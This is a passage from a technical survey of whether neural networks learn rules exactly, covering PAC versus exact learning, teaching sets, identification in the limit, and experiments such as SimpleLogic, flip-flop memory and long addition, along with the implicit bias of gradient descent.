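examples from the distribution D. If the proposal is wrong on one of them, the learner uses this example as a counterexample. If the proposal passes the whole batch, the learner stops and outputs it. A proposal with an expected loss above ε passes with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i}\le e^{-\varepsilon q_i}\le \frac{\delta}{2^i}$$

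The probability of ever accepting such a proposal is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ, so the result is a PAC learner. The batches have to grow because the learner may not know how many proposals it will make. With batches of equal size, the bound on the total probability of a false "yes" would grow with every proposal.

For the insurer's policy, with ε and δ both set to 1%, the first batch has 530 examples and the twenty-first has 1,917. Even if the learner needs all 21 batches, it draws only about 25,700 examples in total.

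The conversion gives up exactness, however, since the strict comparison would almost certainly pass a test on 530 uniformly random pairs.

### Why the conversion does not work in reverse

If one-way functions exist, an efficient PAC learner cannot always be turned into an efficient exact learner, even with a teacher who answers equivalence queries. Blum proves this in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* by constructing a class of rules that a learner can PAC-learn in polynomial time, but for which no polynomial-time learner has a polynomial mistake bound. By Littlestone's conversion, no polynomial-time learner can learn this class exactly from equivalence queries either, even if it may propose any function that it can compute efficiently.

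The construction uses an exponentially long sequence of strings. From any string in the sequence, a learner can quickly compute any later one, even if it is exponentially many steps ahead, but cannot efficiently compute an earlier one. Similarly, an example from the sequence makes all later labels easy to predict, while the earlier labels still look random.

With random examples, the learner keeps the earliest string it has seen and predicts the label of every string after it. It can go wrong only on earlier strings, which are unlikely to appear if the sample is large enough. After 459 examples, the chance that they make up more than 1% of the distribution is below 1%. An opponent, however, can present the sequence from the end to the beginning. The learner then cannot predict the next label, so it is wrong about half the time and makes more mistakes than any polynomial bound allows.

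The obstacle is computing time, not information. Blum notes that if the inputs are strings of n binary digits, a learner with unlimited computing power can learn the same classes in both models. Blum designed his class to separate the models, so his result does not imply the same for a rule such as addition.

### Choosing the examples for a learner

A teacher who knows the rule can also choose all the examples. A *teaching set* is a small set of examples from which a given learner learns exactly the rule. In the simplest case, the learner may output any function in its hypothesis class that fits the examples, so the teacher must rule out every function except the right one. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest rule. It is one for the two comparisons. It is two for the free-delivery thresholds, because the teacher can show the threshold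 and the value just below it.

The class of all linear classifiers has an enormous teaching dimension. For every pair of equal numbers, such as (0, 0), some linear classifier differs from the comparison "at least" only on that pair. To teach "at least" for 32-bit numbers, the teacher would therefore have to include all 4.3 billion equal pairs as examples.

The teacher needs far fewer examples if it knows how the learner chooses between functions that fit. A *maximum-margin* learner picks the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest examples on either side. György and colleagues prove (Proposition B.1) that for any linear rule on a finite set of inputs with d components, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough for this learner to learn the rule exactly. The proof assumes that the rule gives both outputs somewhere. For a pair of 32-bit numbers (d = 64),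 that is at most 130 examples.

The proof starts with the maximum-margin classifier for the complete list of inputs. Only the inputs closest to the boundary determine its weights. The weight vector is a sum of positive multiples of differences between one of these inputs with label 1 and one with label 0. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most d + 1 of these differences are enough. Each difference involves two inputs, so at most 2d + 2 inputs are needed.

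A small case shows how such a set works. Let a and b be numbers from 0 to 3, each with two binary digits. The teacher shows (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) with label 1, and (0, 1) and (1, 2) with label 0. Write the weighted sum as α₂a₂ + α₁a₁ − β₂b₂ − β₁b₁, where a₂ is the twos digit of a and a₁ is its ones digit, and likewise for b. If we fix the scale so that every sum for label 1 exceeds every sum for label 0 by at least 1, then comparing the examples gives

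$$\alpha_1\ge 1,\qquad \beta_1\ge 1,\qquad \alpha_2\ge\alpha_1+1,\qquad \beta_2\ge\beta_1+1$$

On this scale, smaller weights mean a larger margin, so the learner chooses α₁ = β₁ = 1 and α₂ = β₂ = 2, which makes the weighted sum a − b. The learner puts the threshold halfway between the two groups, at −½, and classifies all 16 pairs correctly, including (3, 3), which it has never seen.

The same pattern works for longer numbers. For each power of two p, the teacher shows (p, p) and (p − 1, p − 1) with label 1, and (p − 1, p) with label 0. For 32-bit numbers, this takes 95 examples rather than 96, because (1, 1) occurs twice.

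The set works because the learner favors a large margin. Suppose we take the weighted sum a − b, subtract 0.01 from the weight of each digit of a, and set the threshold to −0.015. This classifier fits all five examples in the small case but is wrong on (3, 3), where the sum is −0.02. A learner that didn't favor a large margin could output it.

György and colleagues expect a neural network with several layers to do very poorly with a teaching set designed for the maximum-margin learner. They add that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and that computing the smallest one may be infeasible. At the extreme, a learner that may output any function can be wrong on every input the teacher leaves out, so only the complete list of inputs guarantees that it is right on all of them.

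### Inputs of unlimited length

No teacher can list every input for addition, because numbers can be arbitrarily long. Gold's identification in the limit allows for this by requiring only that the learner eventually settle on a correct guess. In the version for functions, the examples are inputs with their correct outputs, and each guess is a program.

Gold proved that no algorithm can do this for every computable function, meaning every function that some program can compute for all inputs. According to *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025), his proof forces any given learner to keep changing its guess forever. In outline, an opponent presents the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with the output 0. The learner must at some point predict 0 for the next input, because a function that stays at 0 is computable. The opponent then makes the next output 1 and returns to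 0 until the learner predicts 0 again. If this goes on forever, the learner is wrong infinitely often. The function is still computable, because a program can simulate both the learner and the opponent.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Differentiable Exact Learning* that Gold also proved the result for learners that ask questions. Choosing the inputs doesn't help because a learner that cannot ask can wait for the input it wants to know about, which will appear eventually.

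The difficulty comes from programs that never finish. A learner could go through all programs in order of size and keep the first one that fits the examples. But if a program has run for a long time without giving an output, the learner cannot tell whether it is slow or will run forever. Papazov and Flammarion show that a time limit removes the difficulty. Functions computable in polynomial time are identifiable in the limit from inputs and outputs alone. Other computable functions are identifiable in the limit if each example also comes with a rough upper bound on the number of steps the computation took.

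### Watching a procedure

Papazov and Flammarion also study a learner that watches the computation. Their model is a *Turing machine*, in which a controller with finitely many states reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. At each step, the learner sees which symbol the controller reads, what it writes in its place and where it moves, but not which state the controller is in. They compare this to a student who watches a teacher write on a blackboard.

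In binary column addition, for example, when a column contains 1 and 1, the teacher sometimes writes 0 and sometimes 1. The student can infer that the teacher is keeping track of something not on the board, namely the carry.

Papazov and Flammarion's Theorem 16 states that every computable function is identifiable in the limit from such observations. The controller is a finite automaton that responds to each symbol immediately, so the learner can check any candidate controller against a recorded trace without waiting for an output that may never come. The learner lists the controllers in order and guesses the first one that fits all the traces so far. Every wrong controller listed before the first correct one eventually fails on some trace, and once they have all failed, the guess stays correct.

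This method can take more than exponential time in the number of states. Theorem 17 shows that, for any learner, no computable function of the machine gives an upper bound on the total length of the examples the learner needs, even if a helpful teacher picks them.

The proof uses Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program T and input w, whether T eventually stops on w:

1. For any T and w, build two machines, Y and N. On an input x, both run T on w for as many steps as x has symbols. If T stops within that time, Y outputs 1 and N outputs 0. Otherwise both stop, and their traces are identical.
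2. If T never stops, Y and N behave identically on every input. If T does stop, they differ, but only on inputs long enough for T to finish.
3. Suppose we could compute a bound on the total length of the examples that the learner needs for Y and for N. If Y and N compute different functions, those examples must include an input on which they behave differently. We could run both machines on every input up to the bound, and the result would tell us whether T stops. That contradicts Turing's result.

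Polynomials are computable functions, so this rules out learning every Turing machine from polynomially many traces of polynomial length. The result holds even for machines whose running time grows linearly with the length of the input. For example, two billing programs could process invoices identically up to some number of lines and differently beyond it, and there is no general way to calculate that number from the programs.

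Papazov and Flammarion do not attribute this to the learner, because a single long example may be enough to tell Y and N apart. It is an open question whether a small number of traces is always enough if some may be very long.

A teacher can also make the traces more informative. For every computable function, Papazov and Flammarion construct a machine that reveals its hidden state by writing a distinctive symbol before each step. A fast algorithm can then learn the function from at most one well-chosen example per entry in the machine's transition table. For finite automata, earlier research used annotations that give the state after every symbol. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) shows that identification in the limit needs only a small set of annotation symbols, which does not have to grow with the number of states.

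### Who could teach a language model

For arithmetic or a shipping tariff, an ordinary computer program can do much of what the teacher does. It can answer any number of membership queries and write out every step of its calculation. Papazov and colleagues have trained small networks on action traces from such programs.

Equivalence queries are much harder to answer. György and colleagues point out that a teacher might have to test a network on every possible input to confirm that it compares two numbers correctly. At a billion pairs per second, testing all pairs of 32-bit numbers would take more than 580 years. They suggest formal verification, which aims to prove how a network behaves without trying each input, or algorithms that search for inputs on which the network fails. Any failure the search finds is a counterexample, but the teacher cannot answer "yes" just because the search finds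 none.

Users and benchmark designers already supply language models with counterexamples, though slowly. Human experts can also answer membership queries if the questions make sense. Angluin mentions X-rays of possible tumors, where a learner might have difficulty generating a realistic image with the features in question. A language model that writes its own questions could have a similar problem if it asks about a parcel without giving the weight, because the question then has no single correct answer.

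Even a perfect teacher would control only part of what a language model learns from because, as György and colleagues note, the model also needs a great deal of other text to learn the language in which people state the problems. The model responds to corrections less predictably than L\*, which after each counterexample proposes an automaton that agrees with every answer in its table. Gradient descent does not guarantee this agreement, so a developer who trains a model on a counterexample has to check whether the model now gets that input right and still gets the earlier ones right.

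## Controlled experiments with networks trained on known rules

The theorems show that a learner can fail to find a rule, but not how often this happens when people train neural networks by gradient descent. Researchers study this by choosing a rule they know completely and writing a program that applies it, which lets them generate as many labeled examples as they need. They train a network on examples from one distribution and test it on examples from another. The rule is the same for both distributions, so a network that has learned it should label every example correctly.

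Training a network on a known rule excludes several common explanations for a failure. The labels contain no mistakes, because a program computes them. The experimenter knows which examples the training data contained. For some tasks, the experimenter can set the network's weights by hand so that it follows the rule on every input, which proves that the network is large enough to represent the rule. An outsider who tests a commercial language model usually has none of this information.

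### Deduction from facts and rules

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this design to test whether a network can learn to draw logical conclusions. Each problem in its dataset, SimpleLogic, lists some facts about a person called Alice, some if-then rules, and a statement to check. The statements all have the form "Alice is X", where X is one of 150 adjectives whose ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and has up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion. The correct answer is "true" if the statement follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise.

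Suppose the facts are that Alice is quiet and that Alice is kind, and the rules are:

- If quiet, then careful.
- If careful and kind, then honest.
- If honest and brave, then proud.

A standard procedure called *forward chaining* finds everything that follows:

1. "Quiet" is a fact, so the first rule adds "careful" to the list of known facts.
2. "Careful" and "kind" are now both known, so the second rule adds "honest".
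3. The third rule also requires "brave", which is not a fact or the conclusion of any rule. Nothing more can be added, so the procedure stops.

The statement "Alice is honest" is therefore true, and its *depth* is 2 because the shortest proof has two successive steps. "Alice is proud" is false only in the sense that it cannot be proved. SimpleLogic has problems of depth 0 to 6.

The network was BERT, a type of transformer, which György and colleagues describe as trained from scratch. It takes the whole problem as input and outputs an answer without writing out any steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that takes at most n − 2 steps, and they built a version by hand that solves all problems up to depth 10.

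In the hand-built network, each layer after the first carries out one round of forward chaining. Every rule has room for three conditions, and dummy conditions that always hold fill any empty places. *Attention*, the mechanism that passes information between positions in a transformer's input, tells each rule which of its conditions are known to hold. It does so imprecisely, with a number between 0.8 and 1 for a condition that holds and between 0 and 0.2 for one that does not. The layer adds the three numbers to get a sum s and computes

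$$10\,\big[\max(0,\,s-2.3)-\max(0,\,s-2.4)\big]$$

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If any condition fails, s is at most 2.2 and the result is exactly 0. So each layer removes the imprecision before the next layer starts.

### Two ways to generate the same problems

Training data for SimpleLogic cannot simply be a uniform sample of all possible problems. With 30 adjectives there are 122,670 possible rules, so each further rule in the list multiplies the number of possible problems by that amount. As a result, more than 99.99% of uniformly drawn problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

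- *Rule-priority* sampling first picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then fills in the facts and rules at random. A program computes the answer by forward chaining.
- *Label-priority* sampling first decides at random which statements are true, then picks facts and rules that agree with these decisions.

Both methods give every SimpleLogic problem a positive probability. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 for each depth. They trained one network on each set and a third on a mixture of the two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth. LP\* is a variant of label-priority sampling that tends to produce more alternative proofs.

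| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
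| Mixture | Mixture | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Mixture | LP\* | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The network trained on label-priority problems gets 99.9% of label-priority problems of depth 2 right, but on rule-priority problems of the same depth it does hardly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. As with the strict comparison, the network fails on the same problems in both tests, and only the probability that those problems appear differs.

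The results in the table are less clear-cut than György and colleagues' summary of perfect accuracy on one distribution and a fall to chance level on the other. The network trained on rule-priority problems is still right on more than 99% of label-priority problems up to depth 2, and comes close to chance only at depth 6. It is also wrong on 4.5% of depth-6 problems from its own training distribution, which already proves that it has not learned the rule. The label-priority results show how much further its average accuracy can fall when the inputs change.

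Training on both kinds of problem did not solve this. The third network did well on the mixture, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% on LP\*, which differs only slightly from label-priority sampling.

Zhang and colleagues also found one of the cues that the networks used. Adding a rule to a problem can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules are more often true. In the rule-priority data, about half of the problems with 38 rules are true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. They built a balanced training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, does not help predict the answer. The network trained on the original rule-priority data scored 88.3% on balanced problems of depth 6, down from 95.5%, which indicates that it had partly relied on the number of rules. A network trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on label-priority problems of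 depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the network trained on the original data.

Removing many such cues at once quickly becomes impractical. For instance, 99.1% of rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length are true. A balanced set needs as many false problems as true ones, so the researchers could keep at most 1.8% of this group and would have to generate about 56 times as many problems to end up with the same number.

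### Training on every step

In their 2025 paper, György and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network, a 10-layer transformer that, like a chatbot, writes its output one token at a time. They trained one version to answer directly and added a second version trained on *reasoning traces*, in which a program had written out forward chaining step by step before the answer. For the problem about Alice, such a trace would list the facts "quiet" and "kind", quote the first rule, state the new fact "careful", and repeat the list with "careful" added. It would then do the same for "honest" and end with the answer "yes".

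Both versions trained only on rule-priority problems. In an evaluation on 2,048 randomly generated problems, the version with traces reached an accuracy of 1.0 on new rule-priority problems and 0.999 on label-priority problems. The version without traces did much worse on both kinds. With traces, the network only had to learn to find the next applicable rule and copy the result into the list, instead of carrying out several rounds of forward chaining internally.

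The 0.999 is not directly comparable with the 57.3% in the table, because György and colleagues used smaller problems, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and generated new training problems continuously instead of reusing a fixed set. Comparing their own two versions gives better evidence for the value of traces.

Even with traces, the network is not exact, because it got at least one problem wrong that forward chaining solves. Its accuracy of 0.999 on label-priority problems means two or three wrong answers if there were 2,048 such problems, or one if the 2,048 were split evenly between the two kinds. The score of 1.0 on rule-priority problems is harder to interpret, because a network that makes rare mistakes can also answer every problem in a test correctly.

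### The rule of three

A simple calculation shows how much an error-free test proves. Suppose a network errs with probability p on a random input from some distribution. It passes N independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)^N. The largest error rate at which a clean result would still happen at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

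Under the *rule of three*, if N trials produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. This means that if the error rate were higher, N trials would produce no errors less than 5% of the time. The approximation is good unless N is small. For ten trials, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

With no errors in 2,048 problems, the bound is about 0.15%, or one error in 680. If only half of those problems were rule-priority ones, the bound is one in 340. To lower it to one in a million, a tester would need three million problems without an error. The program that wrongly compares equal numbers errs on one in 4.3 billion random pairs, so lowering the bound to its actual error rate would take about 13 billion trials without an error.

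Like any measured average, the bound applies only to the distribution the test problems came from, so an error-free test on rule-priority problems puts no limit on the error rate for label-priority problems.

### Shallow networks for long computations

Forward chaining in SimpleLogic takes only a few rounds. Other rules require a step for every symbol of the input, such as the café's stamp card, where each coffee changes the number of stamps. A *recurrent* network can follow such a finite automaton naturally, because it reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. A transformer processes all symbols in parallel and has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols in a long input, so it cannot use a separate layer for each step.

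In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can give an automaton's correct state after every symbol with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the length of the input. They call such a solution a shortcut. Unlike a statistical shortcut, it is exactly right on every input of the given length.

One such solution combines steps in pairs. Each purchase acts as a function from the old number of stamps to the new one. A coffee turns 0 into 1, 1 into 2, and 2 back into 0, and any other purchase leaves the number unchanged. Each round merges pairs of successive functions into single functions with the same combined effect. Three rounds reduce eight purchases to four functions, then two, then one. For 1,024 purchases, ten rounds are enough. In general, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on T symbols with a number of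 layers proportional to log T.

Some automata need even fewer layers. The stamp card needs only one, because attention can count the coffees so far and the rest of the layer can find the remainder after division by three. Liu and colleagues show that for a large family of automata, the number of layers does not have to grow with the length of the input. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they are arbitrarily rearranged is not in this family. A fixed number of layers is not enough for such automata on long inputs, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false or the network is allowed to become impractically large.

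These theorems establish which solutions exist but not whether training finds them, so Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a wide variety of automata. Gradient descent found solutions that worked nearly perfectly on inputs from the training distribution. The networks did poorly on other distributions and on sequences longer than those in training. They also did worse than recurrent networks when the training data contained less information about the correct states. Transformers did learn the step-by-step solution when the researchers trained them to write out the intermediate states and to focus on recent ones.

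### Remembering a single bit

In a second study, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) reduced the task to storing one bit, as an electronic circuit called a flip-flop does. The input is a sequence of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After a read instruction, the network must output the bit from the most recent write. For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the correct output is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent this rule exactly.

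Every sequence had 256 instructions. In the training data, 80% of instructions were "ignore", with the rest divided equally between "write" and "read". The researchers then tested the networks on two other distributions, one with 98% "ignore" instructions and one with 10%.

All valid sequences can occur in training, but some are very rare. For a read instruction late in a sequence, the chance that the previous 100 instructions contain no write is 0.9^100 in the training data, or about one in 38,000. When 98% of instructions are "ignore", it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A network that often gets the bit wrong over such distances could therefore score almost perfectly on an ordinary test.

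The standard network in the study was a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters. Such networks can appear to learn the task perfectly when tested on the training distribution, but they made occasional errors with no clear pattern on the other two distributions. The errors occurred both when the last write was distant and in sequences with few "ignore" instructions, where the last write is usually only one or two instructions back. The error rate varied considerably between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, and even between different points in the same training run.

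Liu and colleagues also trained 100 single-layer LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on one-twentieth as many examples, and all of them scored 100%. Applied to these training runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of LSTMs trained this way would fail the same test. The researchers note that recurrent networks may still fail if they have to remember the bit for much longer.

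Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find out what reduces errors. More data from the original distribution, longer training and larger networks all helped somewhat. Penalizing attention spread over many positions reduced errors by a factor of about ten. Including the rare kinds of sequence in training was by far the most effective change. When the training data mixed sequences with 10%, 90% and 98% "ignore" instructions, 6 of 25 networks made no detected errors.

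These six networks may or may not be exact. The tests covered more than 300,000 predictions, so the rule of three puts their error rate below about one in 100,000 on the tested distributions, if the predictions are treated as independent. Two of those distributions were now also in the training mixture, so the tests no longer measured how the networks handle unfamiliar kinds of sequence. The other 19 networks, with the same design and training mixture, still made errors.

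### Adding numbers longer than any in training

*Length generalization* means correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. Arithmetic is the usual test, because the same procedure works for numbers of any length. The Neural GPU, a network that Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015, seemed to have learned this procedure. The network resembles a cellular automaton, in which every cell of a grid repeatedly applies the same local rule. Its training data consisted of sums and products of binary numbers with up to 20 digits, with no intermediate steps. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) reports that the best versions handled random numbers with at least 2,000 digits.

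Random sums of this length are easier than they look. In binary addition, a carry starts where both digits are 1, which happens in a quarter of all columns. It passes through the next column if exactly one of the digits there is 1, which has a probability of ½. In a sum of two random 2,000-digit numbers, the expected number of carries that pass through at least k further columns is therefore at most

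$$2000\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac{1}{2^k}=\frac{500}{2^k}$$

This falls below one at k = 9, so the longest carry in such a sum typically passes through only about nine columns. The chance of a carry through 30 or more columns is less than one in two million. Yet sums with carries that long are easy to construct. In the binary sum 1111 + 0001 = 10000, the carry passes through every column, and the same happens when the first number is 2,000 ones.

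Price and colleagues (2016) found that the Neural GPU failed on sums with long carries and on symmetric inputs, such as numbers made of one repeated digit. Papazov and colleagues, describing that work, report that every trained Neural GPU failed on some highly regular inputs with only a few digits, well within the lengths it had trained on. Only a few combinations of random starting weights and training settings produced networks that could handle 2,000 random digits. Testing on longer random numbers would not have exposed the problem, because those numbers would mostly have added more short carries.

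Transformers have since become the main subject of this research. Researchers have tried several ways to make long addition easier for them:

- They reverse the digits of the answer, so that the network writes the ones digit first, as in column addition, and has each carry when it needs it.
- They label the digits by position, so that the network can tell which ones belong in the same column.
- They train the network to write out intermediate steps on a "scratchpad".

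Lee and colleagues (2024) and McLeish and colleagues (2024) made major advances in this way, but György and colleagues point out that perfect length generalization remained out of reach. Hou and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the full record of a Turing machine's steps. Papazov and colleagues argue that because this record includes the machine's internal state transitions, the network only has to memorize the algorithm rather than discover it.

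In their 2026 paper, Papazov and colleagues wrote that the best transformers can handle numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, citing Hou and colleagues among others. Their 2025 paper gave a range of two to three times. Each range comes from a short review of earlier work, so the difference is weak evidence of progress between 2025 and 2026.

"Success" in the 2026 figure means that more than 95% of answers are completely correct, which allows almost one wrong sum in 20. Accuracy then falls quickly as the numbers get longer. A network that trains on 20-digit numbers and reaches seven times that length would be mostly right up to 140 digits, but not exact at that length. Small recurrent networks that learn to move over a grid and write on it have reached thousands of digits, though they learn from a record of every action rather than from answers alone.

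### From small networks to large language models

An error in one of these experiments proves that the particular trained network does not follow the rule. It is weaker evidence about other networks, even those of the same design, as the 25 transformers trained on rare flip-flop sequences show. Supporting a claim about a training method requires many training runs, and supporting one about transformers in general requires an argument that also applies to networks nobody has trained.

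Zhang and colleagues suggest that their conclusions extend naturally to other neural models, and write that a model trained on one distribution "fails almost inevitably on a different distribution". The later network with reasoning traces is evidence against a broad reading of this claim. It was trained only on rule-priority problems, yet it answered 99.9% of label-priority problems correctly, but still not all.

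Large language models differ from the networks in these studies in ways that could matter. They are trained on huge amounts of text, which may include explanations of the rule and worked examples of its rarest cases. They can also write out their reasoning before they answer. More varied data and written steps both reduced errors in small networks, which gives some reason to expect that they help large models too. The evidence that size alone helps is weaker. In the flip-flop study, larger networks and longer training helped far less than training on rare sequences did, and sometimes reduced errors on one test distribution while increasing them on the other. But these networks had millions of parameters and were trained on a single task, and the trend may not continue in models that are thousands of times larger.

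Liu and colleagues suspect that memory errors like those in their experiment account for some of the reasoning mistakes of large language models, which may perform similar operations internally. They say that testing this hypothesis was far beyond the scope of their study, partly because researchers have too little control over the training data of such models.

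## Studies of why training settles on an almost-correct rule

A network can fail to learn a rule it can represent. Zhang and colleagues built a SimpleLogic network by hand that uses only a small proportion of BERT's parameters, yet none of the networks they trained followed the rule exactly. *Mind The Gap* (2025) calls such a difference between the true algorithm and the learned one an "expressivity-trainability gap".

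An almost-correct rule could result from the loss that training minimizes, the training method's bias toward some of the functions that fit the data, or the network's architecture. Researchers have proved results about all three, though mostly for models much simpler than a transformer.

### A loss that never reaches zero

For a yes-or-no rule, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u measures how strongly the classifier favors the correct answer. The loss is positive for every u. A classifier that is right on all its training examples can still lower its loss by increasing its weights, so gradient descent keeps changing them.

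Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where these changes lead. They studied linear classifiers on *separable* data, meaning data that some linear classifier fits perfectly. After t steps, the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the weight vector of the maximum-margin classifier and ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the outputs, and the direction converges to that of ŵ.

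This happens because an example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as u grows. If u is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence. Eventually, only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and these determine the maximum-margin classifier.

The convergence is very slow. For almost all data sets, the distance between the direction after t steps and the final direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Training must run for about a million steps to halve the distance that remained at step one thousand, and for about a trillion steps to halve it again. By then the loss is about a billionth of what it was at step one thousand, so a developer who watches only the loss would have stopped long before.

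György and colleagues simulated this for the comparison rule, using a small teaching set for the maximum-margin learner. To avoid tuning the step size, they used gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training reached the exact rule, but so slowly that they plotted time on an exponential scale.

Longer numbers are harder partly because an exact classifier needs weights of very different sizes. It must output 0 on (7, 8) and 1 on (8, 8). These pairs differ only in a, so the weight of a's eights digit must exceed the combined weights of its ones, twos and fours digits. Each digit must likewise outweigh all the lower digits combined, so with 32-bit numbers the top digit needs more than a billion times the weight of the lowest.

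György and colleagues mention more aggressive step sizes as a possible remedy but don't know whether these would work for language models. Soudry and colleagues proved their theorem for linear classifiers trained with ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't cover language models. They note that adaptive methods such as Adam change which classifier training converges to, and György and colleagues used a variant of Adam for their own logic network.

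### When the maximum-margin classifier is wrong

Gradient descent can converge to the wrong rule when the training set is chosen less carefully. In their second simulation, György and colleagues drew the training examples at random from the *support vectors*, the inputs closest to the boundary. For the comparison rule, these are the pairs in which a equals b or is one less than b. They measured the share of all inputs that the maximum-margin classifier got right, and found that the number of examples it needed to classify every input correctly grew exponentially with the number of digits.

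A handful of equal pairs, which make up about half of these examples, is enough to choose between "at least as large" and "strictly larger", but this learner has to choose between all linear classifiers. With four binary digits there are 31 support vectors, and only (7, 8) has different top digits in a and b. Until that pair turns up, the two top digits are equal in every example. The maximum-margin learner picks the smallest weights that keep the two labels a fixed distance apart, so it gives the same weight to two digits that always agree. It therefore gives the same output on (8, 0) and (0, 8), and one of the answers is wrong.

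The same is true of any two inputs that differ only in which number has the top digit. The classifier therefore gets at least a quarter of all pairs wrong, even if it fits every example it has received. For 32-bit numbers, the one informative pair takes about 8.6 billion examples to appear, on average.

Training can also destroy a rule that a network already follows. György and colleagues cite an invited talk by Guy Van den Broeck, a co-author of the SimpleLogic study, *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?* (2023). They report that he set a transformer's weights to solve a logical reasoning problem exactly, and that further training on examples of the problem could make the solution inexact. There is little published evidence for this. The slides for a later talk, Van den Broeck's *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), include only one slide on the finding,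 marked "Preview" and without data, and the statement "we don't understand what is going on".

György and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. For linear classifiers, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues proves that such unlearning can happen, because it holds for any starting weights. Suppose training starts from the exact rule for four-digit numbers, with the weighted sum a − b + ½, and uses all the support vectors except (7, 8):

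1. The top digits of a and b are equal in every example, so each step changes their weights by the same amount. The difference between these two weights, which starts at 16, never changes.
2. The weights of the lower digits keep growing, because larger weights reduce the loss.
3. Eventually the lower digits outweigh the top one. The classifier then outputs 0 on (8, 7), as if 8 were smaller than 7.

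With small enough steps, the training loss falls throughout training unless it starts at zero. This can happen with the hinge loss, which is zero when the weights get every example right by a set amount. The gradient is then also zero, so the weights don't change.

It is unknown whether the same mechanism affected Van den Broeck's transformer. Another possibility is that small weight changes broke a delicate construction. For example, each layer of the hand-built SimpleLogic network relies on two thresholds only 0.1 apart.

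### The simplest function that fits

Training data may leave out some kinds of input. Suppose a light is on when its two switches are both up or both down. If 1 stands for "up" and "on", and −1 for "down" and "off", the rule is x₁·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the two switches. If the second switch is up in every training example, x₁ fits the data as well as x₁·x₂ does. A learner that picks x₁ is wrong whenever the second switch is down, because the correct output is then −x₁.

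Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which function training produces in such cases. Any function of digits with values ±1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of digits. The function's *degree* is the number of digits in the longest product in that sum. They found that several kinds of network tend to learn the *minimum-degree interpolator*, the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. In the example, this function is x₁.

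A difference in learning speed is enough to produce such a preference. Suppose a model outputs c₁x₁ + c₂x₁x₂, and gradient descent starts both coefficients at zero. On the training data x₁ and x₁x₂ are always equal, so both coefficients grow until they sum to 1. If they grow at the same speed, each ends at ½, and the model outputs 0 whenever the second switch is down. If c₁ grows a hundred times as fast, the coefficients end at 100/101 and 1/101, and the output with the second switch down is 99/101 · x₁, which has the wrong sign.

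The learned function can also be wrong on very few inputs. Abbe and colleagues consider a majority vote among three people in which the first two never both vote −1 in the training data. The true rule and the minimum-degree interpolator are

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)\quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$$

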